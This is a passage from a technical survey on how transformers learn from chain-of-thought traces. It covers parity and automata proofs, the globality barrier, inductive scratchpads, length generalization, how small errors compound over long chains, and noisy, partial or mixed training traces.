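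A model that has learned from written steps may not need to keep writing them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from traces and then, as training removes the trace symbols, learn to answer in a single step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a deeper transformer trained in stages. Both results are theoretical counterparts to the multiplication experiment of Bai and colleagues.

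### Any efficient computation, given a fine enough trace

Wies and colleagues extended their proof from parity to every function computable in polynomial time, using a trace that records the output of each logic gate in a circuit for the function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from answers alone.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that the model can be even simpler. In his linear predictors, each new bit depends only on whether a weighted sum of the earlier bits passes a threshold. A single threshold can't compute the parity of two bits, but a model that writes one intermediate bit can. It first writes *a* = 1 if both bits are 1, and then answers 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*a* is at least 1. Both rules are thresholds, and a trace that includes *a* gives labelled examples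 of each, which standard linear classification algorithms can learn from.

The general theorem works the same way. For any function that a Turing machine computes in time *T*(*n*) on inputs of length *n*, there is a set of traces of length polynomial in *T*(*n*) from which a linear predictor can efficiently learn a good approximation. Learning each step to an error of *ε*/*T* is enough to keep the chance of any error in a chain of *T* steps below *ε*.

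Malach defines a class's length complexity as the number of intermediate tokens it needs, and shows that a shorter trace can make each step harder to learn. Computing the parity of 64 bits takes 63 trace entries if each entry combines two symbols, but only nine if each combines eight. For each of the first entries, the learner then has to find the right set of eight bits among more than four billion, instead of the right pair among 2,016.

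Malach trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention on traces of long multiplication. It got 96.9% of new products of two four-digit numbers exactly right. The theorem and the experiment both concern a fixed length, and the theorem cannot be extended to longer chains because it uses a separate predictor for each position. Someone also has to supply the traces, which for most functions requires already having a program that computes the function.

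### The globality barrier

The proof for parity averages over many possible targets, so it doesn't apply to a task with a single fixed target. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* proposes another measure of difficulty, the globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the counts of how often each token appears, give a usable amount of information about the answer. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the input length. For a parity of *k* bits, with *k* at most half the input, the globality degree is *k*, because any *k* − 1 bits give no information about it.

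The paper's main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2*n* points, which form either one large cycle or two cycles of *n* points each. The model has to decide whether two given points are connected. Any *n* − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least *n*. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations once *n* reached 7.

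The paper conjectures that an ordinary transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the task's globality stays constant as inputs grow. It proves the "only if" part for a variant of the task with either one cycle or three, assuming gradient descent on the whole data distribution with limited precision or added noise. The same result holds even if the model can write extra tokens before answering, as long as training doesn't supervise them.

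Supervised steps can lower a task's globality. If the trace follows the edges from one of the two points, each entry requires only the next edge, and the globality falls to 3. For a trace of running parities, it is 2. Transformers learned both tasks easily with these traces.

Short problems can sometimes replace supervised steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies a one-layer linear transformer that writes its own steps on a graph task and gets a reward only for a correct final answer. Training provably leads it to follow the graph one point at a time and to extrapolate to longer chains, if enough of the training problems need only a few steps. As the share of such problems goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible. This fits the globality result, since the cycle task has only long problems and so no short ones that a model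 could learn from first. Answer-only training may need a good mix of lengths more than it needs extra tokens.

### The inductive scratchpad

Low globality makes a trace easy to learn on the training distribution, but it doesn't guarantee success on longer chains. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* tested this by training a model on problems whose traces took 6 steps and testing it on problems that took 12. All the graphs had 24 points, so the test inputs were no longer than the training inputs. The model soon became perfect on the training distribution but still failed on the 12-step problems. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the number of steps.

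The model can attend to all the previous states, so the rule it learns can depend on how many there are. The inductive scratchpad prevents this. Special tokens mark where each state begins and ends. When the model writes a new state, a mask hides every earlier state except the last, and the model numbers the positions as if that state came directly after the question. The model therefore learns one function *g* with *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *g*(*Q*, *s*ᵢ), where *Q* is the question and *s*ᵢ the current state. Its input at step 12 is the same as it would be at step 2 with the same question and state.

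With this change, the model generalized from 6 steps to 12. The scratchpad also helped on longer inputs.

| Task | Longest in training | Longest reached |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed |
| Addition, with random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition, with random tokens and shifted operands | 4 digits | 26 digits |

These improvements are large, but they don't amount to generalization to every length. The reason may be that the mask hides old states but leaves the whole question visible, so the model still has to find the right digit in a question that grows with the sum. One of the two versions of addition does this by tracking the digits' positions. The other shifts the numbers at each step, which generalizes to longer sums but requires a less natural input format.

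### State tracking with a learned search

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove how far a transformer can extrapolate when it has to learn where to find the next instruction.

Their task gives the model a starting value, such as *a* = 3, and a list of clauses such as *b* = *a* + 2 and *c* = *b* + 5, with all sums modulo 6. The model writes *b* = 5 and then *c* = 4. In general, each of *L* clauses applies an action to one variable to produce the next, and the trace gives the values in order. For each new line, the model needs the clause it has just written, which contains the current value, and the clause with the next action, which contains the same variable name. It then has to apply the action to the value.

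The model is a one-layer transformer without position codes. Attention does the finding, and the feedforward layer applies the action. Huang and colleagues train the two parts separately:

1. On problems of length 1, only the two necessary clauses are present, so attention can stay uniform while gradient descent trains the feedforward layer.
2. On problems of length 2, the feedforward layer stays fixed while gradient descent trains attention to pick out the right clauses.

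The feedforward layer applies the same rule at every length, but attention changes with length because it always gives some weight to irrelevant clauses, and a longer problem has more of them. If the irrelevant clauses receive a share *ε* of the attention at length 2, their share at length *L* is at most about *Lε*/(1 + *Lε*), ignoring constants. At length 100, this bound is 9% if *ε* is 0.001, but 50% if *ε* is 0.01. Training therefore has to concentrate attention far more than short problems require.

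By the first theorem, gradient training finds the right step when the actions are simply transitive, meaning that exactly one action takes any given value to any other. Addition modulo 6 is an example. Let *d* be the size of the vocabulary. For some constant *c* between 0 and 1, training on lengths 1 and 2 reduces the irrelevant share to order *d*⁻ᶜ. The model's accuracy is then at least 1 − 1/poly(*d*) at every length up to order *d*ᶜ, where poly(*d*) is some polynomial in *d*. If *c* were one half and the vocabulary had 10,000 values, this guarantee would hold up to lengths on the order of 100.

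The second theorem covers all permutations of *n* values, where many actions have the same effect on a given value. With five values, 24 of the 120 permutations take 1 to 2. Attention to the wrong clause can therefore produce the right answer, so the training error can become small before attention is well concentrated. Huang and colleagues call such clauses distractors. They prove only that the share of attention on irrelevant clauses falls below a constant smaller than 0.01, and that a model trained with their procedure on problems up to a given length can solve problems twice as long. They state informally that ordinary training generalizes only by a constant factor on this task, but the evidence that the model fails on longer problems comes from their experiments, not from the formal theorem.

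Distractors can't be the whole explanation, either. With permutations of five values, a random clause has a one-in-five chance of giving the right next value. With addition modulo 6, the chance is one in six, because the clause may happen to contain the same action. Another difference in the proof is that, for permutations, the feedforward layer responds with unequal strength to actions and values, which makes it harder for training to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

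The guarantee after training also depends on what the trace records. Suppose the actions shuffle five cups, with a ball under one of them. If the trace records the arrangement of all five cups, exactly one shuffle takes any given arrangement to any other, so the actions are simply transitive. If it records only the ball's position, 24 shuffles are consistent with each move. The induction argument applies equally to both traces, because each contains everything that later steps need, but the guarantee is much stronger when the trace records the full arrangement.

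### Extending the range by self-training

For permutations, Huang and colleagues prove that a model can extend its own range. A model that has learned length 2ᵏ can, by the theorem, already solve problems of length 2ᵏ⁺¹, so it generates traces for them and trains on those traces. Doubling the length at most doubles the irrelevant share of attention, so the new traces are still correct, and the further training brings the share back down. After a number of rounds proportional to log *d*, the model solves every length that the supply of variable names allows. The longer problems need no human-written traces, but the model's own traces must be correct, so the procedure doubles the length each round instead of jumping straight to the longest problems.

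The experiments used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, to train a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. At test time the model wrote the whole chain itself, and a problem counted as correct only if every step was right. After training on length 5, the model was nearly perfect up to length 160 on addition modulo 6, but on permutations of five values it succeeded only up to a small multiple of the training length. After self-training at lengths 10, 20 and 40, it was nearly perfect on permutations at length 160 too.

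Measurements of attention mostly agree with the theory. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the clauses, attention moved with the variable names to their new places. At lengths 10 and 20, attention on the next action's clause fell for later steps with permutations but stayed fairly even with addition. Attention on the clause with the current value showed the reverse pattern, yet addition had no visible loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues conjecture that reliable attention to the next action matters most.

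### What the proofs assume about training

The strongest guarantees about longer inputs, from Ahuja and Mansouri's theorems and the induction argument, still apply only to idealized learners that fit the data exactly. The proofs about gradient descent show how training reaches a good function, but for simpler models and mostly for one length at a time. Wies and colleagues, Kim and Suzuki, and Malach all fix the input length in advance. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026), gradient descent learns a whole iterative procedure from supervision on its first step alone, but part of the attention layer stays fixed there too. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) analyzes the attention and linear layers as they train together, for a one-layer transformer that needs written steps to compute parity.

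Huang and colleagues come closest to answering the question of longer inputs, since they prove both that training succeeds and that the trained model extrapolates. Their proof assumes unlimited data, a vocabulary that grows without bound, a cap on the model's outputs, and training in separate stages. It also assumes that training changes only two of the 25 blocks of the attention weight matrix, the two that compare variable names. Their experiments suggest that not all of these assumptions are necessary, because Adam found similar solutions with finite data. But the clauses still came in a fixed five-token format with each variable name in a known position, whereas a model that reads ordinary text has to learn where one instruction ends and the next begins.

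Their theorem also measures accuracy one step at a time, with the correct earlier steps supplied. Each step has a small chance of error, at most 1/poly(*d*), but the induction argument requires that chance to be zero.

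## What small errors in the learned step do over long chains

The induction argument works only if the learned step matches the true one exactly, but training usually produces one that is slightly wrong. How much this matters depends on how long the chain is and how later steps affect an error.

### Occasional wrong steps

If each step is wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps has no errors with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find how long a chain can get before the chance of an error-free chain falls to one half. The limit is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows a chain about ten times as long.

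The formula applies only if a single error ruins the answer, and whether it does depends on the task. Once a parity machine writes the wrong state, it stays wrong until a second error cancels the first. With the same error rate, its answer after 1,000 steps is right about 57% of the time, although only 37% of its runs have no errors. Some other machines recover without a second error. If the state is just the last three bits of the input, three correct steps in a row restore it after any error, so the final state is right at least 99.7% of the time at every length.

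The formula also assumes that every step is equally reliable. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asking them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word. But among those that answered without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then edited the earlier turns to contain wrong totals. They counted an update as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Even so, the more wrong totals the earlier turns contained, the more often a model made a new mistake at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before each answer largely avoided it.

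*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a simple recurrence to describe how such an effect could build up. Each step's chance of failure is a baseline plus a constant *c* times the sum of all earlier chances, so the chance grows by a factor of 1 + *c* per step. With a baseline of 0.1% and *c* = 0.01, it reaches 0.27% after 100 steps. The paper offers the recurrence only as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

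*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the independent-error formula is too pessimistic for ordinary text, because most of the risk of error is in a few key tokens and context nearly determines the rest. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 each have a 1% error rate and the others have none, the whole text is correct about 90% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time. A trace for addition or parity is closer to the second case, since nearly every entry matters.

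### Errors that grow, persist or fade

When the state is a number, the learned step can be slightly wrong every time. Suppose the state starts at 1, each step multiplies it by a fixed factor, and the learned factor is too large by 0.01.

| True factor | Learned factor | True and learned state after 10 steps | True and learned state after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.35 and 0.39 | both below 0.0001 |
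| 1 | 1.01 | 1 and 1.10 | 1 and 2.70 |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 2.59 and 2.84 | 13,781 and 34,064 |

In the first row, the gap between the two states never exceeds 0.041. If each step also adds 1 to the state, the true state settles at 10 and the learned one at about 11.1, so the error is permanent but stops growing. An approximately learned step function therefore works well enough when the true process damps disturbances, but much less well when it preserves or magnifies them.

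*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, to a first approximation, the error after each step is the new error from that step plus the old error multiplied by the slope of the learned function. When the state contains many numbers, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks errors in particular directions. Errors grow exponentially if the largest eigenvalue is above 1 in size and add up roughly linearly if it is close to 1. Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, so it measures only the new error.

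Ainslie and colleagues trained 29 networks to imitate a chaotic system of waves. Networks that predicted the next state directly had eigenvalues well above 1, and their errors grew much faster than they would in the true system. Others predicted a rate of change and took a small step in that direction, which kept their eigenvalues close to 1. Error growth therefore depends on the slope of the learned function, which can be wrong even when the network closely matches the true values. If a network learns a factor of 1.005 per step when the true factor is 0.995, it is off by only 1%, but errors that should shrink will grow.

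Errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the system and the teacher are both stable, according to Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They consider a learner that imitates recorded control actions, as a robot might, without knowing how the system responds to them. In their construction, the recordings fit two systems that need different corrections, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the teacher well makes one of the systems unstable. Sufficiently varied recordings avoid the problem. When the actions are discrete tokens, errors compound at most polynomially.

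Writing each state as a definite token should also limit how much errors compound, as Nye and colleagues noted. A model that stores parity as a hidden number, +1 for *even* and −1 for *odd*, lacks this protection. Reading a 1 multiplies the number by −1, so a state of 0.95 becomes −0.95 and the error of 0.05 remains. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) proves that recurrent models whose update is linear in the state cannot correct drift between such states if they preserve the states exactly. A nonlinear update can push 0.95 back toward 1, and in the paper's experiments, models with state-dependent updates shrank errors that the researchers injected.

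*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines language models that run the same layers repeatedly. When the researchers fixed the factor by which the internal state carries over between rounds at 1.0, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse once the model ran for more rounds than in training.

### A model that learns gradient descent from traces

Takanami and Pehlevan study linear regression, a case simple enough to calculate how the training traces determine these eigenvalues. The model receives *L* examples, each with *D* input numbers and a noisy output, and has to estimate the *D* weights that relate inputs to outputs. The trace records *K* steps of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples, starting with every weight at zero. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) had earlier used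 this kind of task to study how a transformer can carry out gradient descent step by step.

Let *s*ₖ be the estimate after *k* steps and *η* the step size. Let *b* be the average of input times output over the examples, and *H* the matrix of average products between pairs of inputs. One step of gradient descent is

*s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*ₖ − *ηHs*ₖ + *ηb*.

The model is one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax. Takanami and Pehlevan fix all of its weights except one *D* × *D* matrix *A*, which leaves

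*s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*ₖ + *HAs*ₖ + *ηb*.

The two rules agree if *A* is −*η* times the identity matrix. The model receives only the examples and the current estimate, so it applies the same rule at every step. After training, it feeds its own estimates back in and runs for more than *K* steps.

An example with a single weight shows what the trace contributes. Let *H* = 1, *b* = 2 and *η* = 0.1, so that the right weight is 2. Gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.38. In the model's first step, *A* multiplies an estimate of zero, so the result is 0.2 whatever *A* is. A one-step trace therefore gives no information about *A*, no matter how many tasks the learner sees. The second step gives 0.4 + 0.2*A*, which equals 0.38 only when *A* = −0.1, the correct value.

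In this model, the learner ends up with the smallest matrix that fits. With one-step traces, that matrix would be *A* = 0, so the estimate would rise by 0.2 at every step. It would pass the right answer at step 10 and reach 20 by step 100.

### Counting equations

With *D* weights, the matrix *A* has *D*² unknown entries. Suppose there are *M* training tasks and each has at least *D* examples. Every trace step after the first then gives *D* equations, one for each weight in the next estimate. The traces supply *M*(*K* − 1)*D* equations altogether, which is more than *D*² when

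*M*(*K* − 1)/*D* > 1.

The left side is the number of tasks per dimension times *K* − 1. Takanami and Pehlevan call it the training CoT budget, shortened here to trace budget.

Enough equations help only if they are independent. Takanami and Pehlevan prove that, with random tasks, each new estimate in a trace points in a direction that the earlier ones did not cover. Each task therefore adds *K* − 1 new directions until all *D* are covered. At that point *A* must agree with gradient descent on every possible estimate, including those that only longer runs reach.

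When a task has *L* < *D* examples, its updates can move the estimate only in the *L* directions those examples span, so each step gives *L* independent equations instead of *D*. The requirement becomes *M*(*K* − 1)*L* > *D*², so the budget must exceed *D*/*L*, the inverse of the context ratio *L*/*D* (the number of examples per dimension). Examples beyond *D* add no equations, so in general the budget must exceed the larger of 1 and *D*/*L*.

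For 96 weights, this gives the following numbers.

| Context ratio | Examples per task | Budget needed | Tasks needed with 2-step traces | Tasks needed with 5-step traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | more than 1 | more than 96 | more than 24 |
| 0.625 | 60 | more than 1.6 | more than about 154 | more than about 38 |

Takanami and Pehlevan derive these thresholds in the limit where the numbers of weights, examples and tasks all go to infinity in fixed proportion, so they are only a guide at 96 weights.

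Only the product of *M* and *K* − 1 matters, so four times as many usable steps per trace can replace four times as many tasks. In practice, extra steps probably help less than extra tasks, because consecutive estimates late in a run of gradient descent can be almost identical, which makes the equations they supply almost identical too. These equations can still be distinguished in exact arithmetic, but a network trained to a small error may not distinguish them. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that when successive states are redundant, shorter traces from more varied tasks may be more informative.

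### Four outcomes in the long run

Below the threshold, the learned matrix still fits the training traces perfectly. The errors on longer runs come entirely from what those traces leave open and from how the learner fills the gap. Takanami and Pehlevan find four kinds of long-run behavior. For 96 weights and two-step traces, they fall at roughly these numbers of tasks:

| Examples per task | Training tasks | Squared error on a long run |
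|---|---|---|
| 192 | fewer than 96 | grows with the square of the number of steps |
| 192 | more than 96 | same as gradient descent |
| 60 | fewer than 55 | grows with the square of the number of steps |
| 60 | 55 to 66 | grows exponentially |
| 60 | 66 to 154 | stays bounded |
| 60 | more than 154 | same as gradient descent |

The figures of 55 and 66 come from solving the paper's boundary equations at a context ratio of 0.625.

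With 192 examples and too few tasks, the model performs gradient descent correctly in the directions that the training estimates covered. In the other directions *A* is zero, so, like the one-weight model with *A* = 0, it keeps adding what it computes from the examples and never subtracts what it has already added. Takanami and Pehlevan call this error accumulation. The error grows linearly with the number of steps, so the squared error grows quadratically.

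Takanami and Pehlevan's experiments at this size use a step size of 0.15 and a noise variance of 0.01. With those settings and 48 tasks, half the required number, the squared error in their formula grows to about 78 after 100 steps. By comparison, guessing zero for every weight gives an error of 1, and gradient descent itself reaches about 0.01.

Error amplification, the exponential kind, occurs when the learned update has an eigenvalue *r* above 1, so that each step magnifies the existing error before adding to it. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.1 in some direction. With *r* = 1, the total error is 1 after 10 steps and 10 after 100. With *r* = 1.05, it is about 1.3 after 10 steps but about 261 after 100. A short test run would not reliably reveal which kind of error a model has.

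In the bounded regime, the model's estimate does not grow without limit, even though the model has not learned gradient descent. Every update lies in the 60 directions that the test examples span, and in those directions the learned rule pulls the estimate toward a fixed point, though generally not the one that gradient descent approaches. Errors in the other 36 directions would persist, but an estimate that starts at zero never moves in those directions.

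Here too, exact recovery means only that the model reproduces gradient descent at every number of steps. Gradient descent cannot determine 96 weights from 60 examples, so its squared error stays above 0.375, the share of the dimensions that the examples don't cover, however long it runs.

### When more traces make long runs worse

Adding correct traces can make long runs worse before it makes them better. With 60 examples per task, increasing the number of training tasks from 50 to 60 changes the error's growth from quadratic to exponential. The error stops growing only beyond about 66 tasks.

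With very few traces, the learned matrix is close to zero in most directions, so the current estimate has little effect on the update and the model adds nearly the same thing at every step. With somewhat more traces, the estimate starts to affect the update. But each short context constrains the update in only some directions, and the smallest matrix that fits all these partial constraints includes errors that can push the estimate the wrong way. More traces shrink these errors until the correct part of the update outweighs them. The dip occurs only when the context ratio is below 1. With longer contexts, each trace step fully determines what *A* does to the current estimate.

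Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why language models in a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues got worse and then recovered during fine-tuning on long traces. The connection is loose, because Ren and colleagues saw the dip as training progressed, whereas the theory compares learners that have each finished training on a different amount of data.

### Checks on fully trained attention

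The theory fixes all but one of the model's matrices, so Takanami and Pehlevan also trained complete attention layers on the same task with 32 weights, 24 examples and two-step traces. One was a linear-attention layer with about 13,000 trainable numbers, compared with 1,024 in the theory. The other was a two-headed layer with ordinary softmax attention. In both, the current estimate could attend only to the examples, so the model had to use them to update it. Each trained model then ran for 128 steps on new tasks.

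With enough traces, both kinds of layer stayed stable far beyond the two steps they had seen. Both also showed the dip, in that long-run error was fairly low with few traces, grew rapidly with an intermediate number, and dropped abruptly once there were enough. The linear layer changed fairly sharply within the failing range, which is consistent with a switch from accumulation to amplification. The softmax layer changed more gradually, probably because its slope depends on the current estimate and so can vary during a single run.

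These experiments make it unlikely that the dip comes only from fixing the other matrices, but they otherwise stay very close to the theory. The inputs are unstructured random numbers, the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the traces contain no mistakes. Each state is an exact list of numbers that contains everything the next step needs, apart from the examples. A language model's trace, by contrast, is made of discrete tokens and often omits information the next step needs.

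Takanami and Pehlevan prove that enough traces determine the matrix when the context ratio is above 1, but for shorter contexts they use approximations from random matrix theory. To find the two boundaries of the exponential regime, they replace the learned matrix with a random one that matches three of its average properties, and they assume that its eigenvalues change sign only at those boundaries. The equation count supports the recovery threshold independently of these steps, but the exact positions of the two boundaries have no comparable support.

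### Repeating a step learned from answers

A learned step can also survive repetition without training on traces. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), Takanami and Pehlevan trained an earlier, similar model to predict the true weights in one step starting from zero, then applied that step repeatedly at test time. In that model, the learned matrix multiplies the whole correction, including the part that comes from the examples, so even the first step depends on the matrix. The rule that a single step from zero carries no information therefore comes from the later model's design and doesn't hold for regression in general.

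When there are more examples than weights and enough tasks, repeating the step learned from answers reduces the error on noise-free test examples exponentially to zero. With a context ratio of 2 and noise-free training data, the threshold is 3.5 tasks per weight, or 336 tasks for 96 weights, compared with 96 tasks for two-step traces. The two models aren't identical, so the ratio of 3.5 only roughly measures how much the trace reduces the number of tasks needed. Their training goals also differ, since the model trained on answers doesn't have to reproduce gradient descent as long as its repeated steps end at the right weights.

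When the number of tasks is below its threshold, the model trained on answers improves for a while as it takes more steps, then gets worse. The best number of steps is inversely proportional to the shortfall in tasks. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a similar limited range of useful steps for transformers that solve graph problems by running one block repeatedly. A block trained for a fixed number of rounds may not have learned the ideal rule for a single round, and more rounds may help only up to a point. The paper proves that the block can still solve test graphs up to a certain difficulty, which depends on how hard the training graphs were and how many rounds the block ran in training.

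## Traces that are partial, mismatched or not used for the answer

The guarantees so far assume that some function in the hypothesis class could have produced the traces. Traces from people or another model may not satisfy this assumption, because they can contain mistakes or follow a procedure that the learner cannot carry out.

### When the class fits the answers but not the traces

Altabaa and colleagues also study the agnostic case, where the class may not contain a function that matches the data. The learner picks the function with the fewest errors, counting an example as an error if any part of its trace or answer is wrong. They point out that a class can contain a function that gets every answer right even though every function in it gets every trace wrong. All the functions then have an error of 100%, so the learner may pick any of them. Training on answers alone still works and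 needs no more examples than usual.

This can happen with the sixteen parity machines. Suppose each trace records the number of ones so far, and the learner reads 0 as *even* and 1 as *odd*. The trace of 1010 is then 1, 1, 2, 2, and no two-state machine can write a 2. If every training string has at least two ones, all sixteen machines fail on every trace, even though the parity machine gets every answer right.

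To measure how much traces help in such cases, Altabaa and colleagues define the agnostic CoT information:

*Ĩ*(*ε*) = the smallest excess trace error among functions whose excess answer error is at least *ε*.

Each excess is the difference from the lowest error in the class. The number of examples in the bound is proportional to 1/*Ĩ*². Unlike the realizable version, *Ĩ* can fall below *ε*. In the parity example, every machine has the same trace error, so *Ĩ* is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Traces still help when functions with worse answers also have much worse traces. If every function whose answers are 5 points worse than the best has a trace error at least 50 points worse, replacing *ε* with *Ĩ* in a bound of this form cuts the number of examples by a factor of 100.

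Scoring whole traces makes the parity example look worse than it would be in practice. If the learner scores each entry separately and the strings are varied, only two machines tie for the best trace score: the parity machine and one that stays in *odd* after the first 1. The learner can then use the answers to tell them apart. Language models train token by token, so they can get this kind of partial credit.

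Altabaa and colleagues suggest that future learners could balance the two kinds of error to avoid fitting the traces too closely when the class is a poor match for them. They give no lower bounds for the agnostic case. Li still listed noisy and partial traces as open extensions in July 2026.

### Random mistakes and mixed data

Random mistakes do less damage than a systematic mismatch. Suppose noise replaces the trace and answer of one four-bit parity example in ten with random ones. All the machines fail on nearly all of the replaced examples, so these examples favor none of them. On the rest, the parity machine is always right and its closest rival matches only half the traces, so the parity machine leads by 45 percentage points across all the examples. But someone who always moves from *odd* to *even* on a 0 writes perfect traces of the wrong machine, and adding more of these traces strengthens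 the evidence for that machine.

For random noise, Altabaa and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of examples that any learner needs. If noise replaces a fraction *e* of the examples with random choices among *N* possible trace-and-answer pairs, the average CoT information in the bound is multiplied by

*C* = (1 − *e*) ln(1 + *N*(1 − *e*)/*e*).

With 1,000 possible pairs, *C* is about 11.4 at 1% noise, 8.2 at 10% and 3.5 at 50%. Going from 1% to 50% noise therefore raises the minimum number of examples by at most a factor of about three. This limit doesn't show that any learner succeeds with so few examples.

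When clean traces are hard to obtain, a learner can combine a few of them with many plain answers, because the upper bound of Altabaa and colleagues adds the two kinds of evidence together. For the iterated linear thresholds, 10 traces and about 204 answers can replace 42 traces.

The bound can understate the benefit of mixing traces with plain answers, because it assumes that the same wrong function is hardest to detect with both kinds of data. In the earlier example where the ones came in pairs, the traces could never distinguish the parity machine from one rival, but a single plain answer for the string 10 does.

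### Correct traces from several sources

A set of correct traces may not fit any one step function, because their sources solve problems in different ways. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) study sources that always give the same answer and are each easy to learn from separately.

In one setting, the source of a trace depends on the problem, as in a data set that combines textbook solutions with executable programs. Each training trace is labeled with its source, so the learner can fit a predictor to each source, but a new problem has no label to show which predictor to use. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably predict the answers much better than chance, even with only two sources. In the proof, each source supplies traces only for problems where its steps can be reconstructed from the final answer, so the traces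 add no information beyond the answers. The learner can still efficiently produce two candidate chains, one of which is usually right.

In another setting, the traces are a random mixture from several sources, with no source labels. Learning is again hard in general with a slowly growing number of sources, although a small subset of traces from one source would be enough to learn from. The difficulty in both settings is computational, because a moderate number of answers determines the function well enough for these classes. Joshi, Magen and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for a learner that chooses its problems in rounds and gets each round's traces from a single source. The number of traces per round doesn't depend on the accuracy required.

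### Traces that omit part of the state

The earlier machine that decides whether the number of ones is divisible by four has to remember the count modulo four, which takes two bits. The low bit is the parity of the count, and the high bit is 1 when the count modulo four is 2 or 3. If the trace shows only the low bit, reading a 1 looks like the same move from *odd* to *even* whether the count modulo four goes from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 0.

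The learner has to work out the high bit from the answers. Suppose it knows that there is one hidden bit, both bits start at 0, and the answer is "yes" when both are 0. The next high bit can depend on the two current bits and the input, which have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and the traces don't rule out any of them. A full trace of 01010101 would identify the rule, because that string uses every transition once.

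The answers do narrow the choice of rule for the high bit. The answer for 11 is "no", so the high bit must be 1 after two ones. The answer for 1111 is "yes", so the high bit must be 0 again after four. By the bound for automata with four states, the answers on all strings up to length six rule out every rule that ever gives a wrong answer. This leaves two rules, one that changes the high bit on the first and third ones and another that changes it on the second and fourth. Both give the same answers at every length, so the learner can use either.

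This works only because the learner knows that a single bit is missing. If the hidden memory had no limit, a machine that behaves differently on long strings could also fit the data. The learner must therefore infer whatever a partial trace omits from the answers alone. If the trace omits a hidden parity of 32 bits, the rest of the trace may not help gradient descent learn it.

When traces were cut short in the automaton experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, the first few entries still showed complete states, so each pair of neighboring entries identified a transition that the automaton could also use later. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) instead lets the learner request the state after any step it chooses, counting a fixed amount of effort per state. For many automata, labeling one state takes less work than writing out the whole chain.

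In planning, restrictions on the rules can also make up for hidden states. A STRIPS model describes each action by the conditions it requires and the facts it changes. According to Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), a learner can recover such a model from valid action sequences without seeing any states, if each action lists all its arguments. Their paper, *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, relaxes that condition by learning from traces with partial information about both actions and states. For chains of steps like those language models produce, Joshi, Magen and colleagues leave open when missing steps make learning hard.

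### The right steps by another route

Even a complete and correct trace doesn't determine how a flexible model gets its answer. A language model can use the whole preceding text to predict each token, so its answer may depend on the question directly as well as on the trace.

Suppose two networks learn parity from traces for strings of up to ten bits. One copies its last written state as the answer. The other ignores the trace and computes the answer from the question, using a circuit that works only for up to ten bits. In the training data, the last state always matches the answer, so both networks fit perfectly. On a 20-bit string, both might write twenty correct states, but only the first is then sure to answer correctly.

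The same ambiguity arises within the trace. A network can compute the seventh state from the sixth state and the seventh bit, or directly from the first seven bits. The induction argument requires the first method, because only that method applies the same small step at every length.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a trace that contains enough information for the answer from a trace that the model uses. One test is to change the last state from *odd* to *even* and see whether the answer changes. Ordinary training data contain no such altered traces, because every trace in them is correct. Fitting the data perfectly therefore doesn't determine how the model responds to an altered trace.

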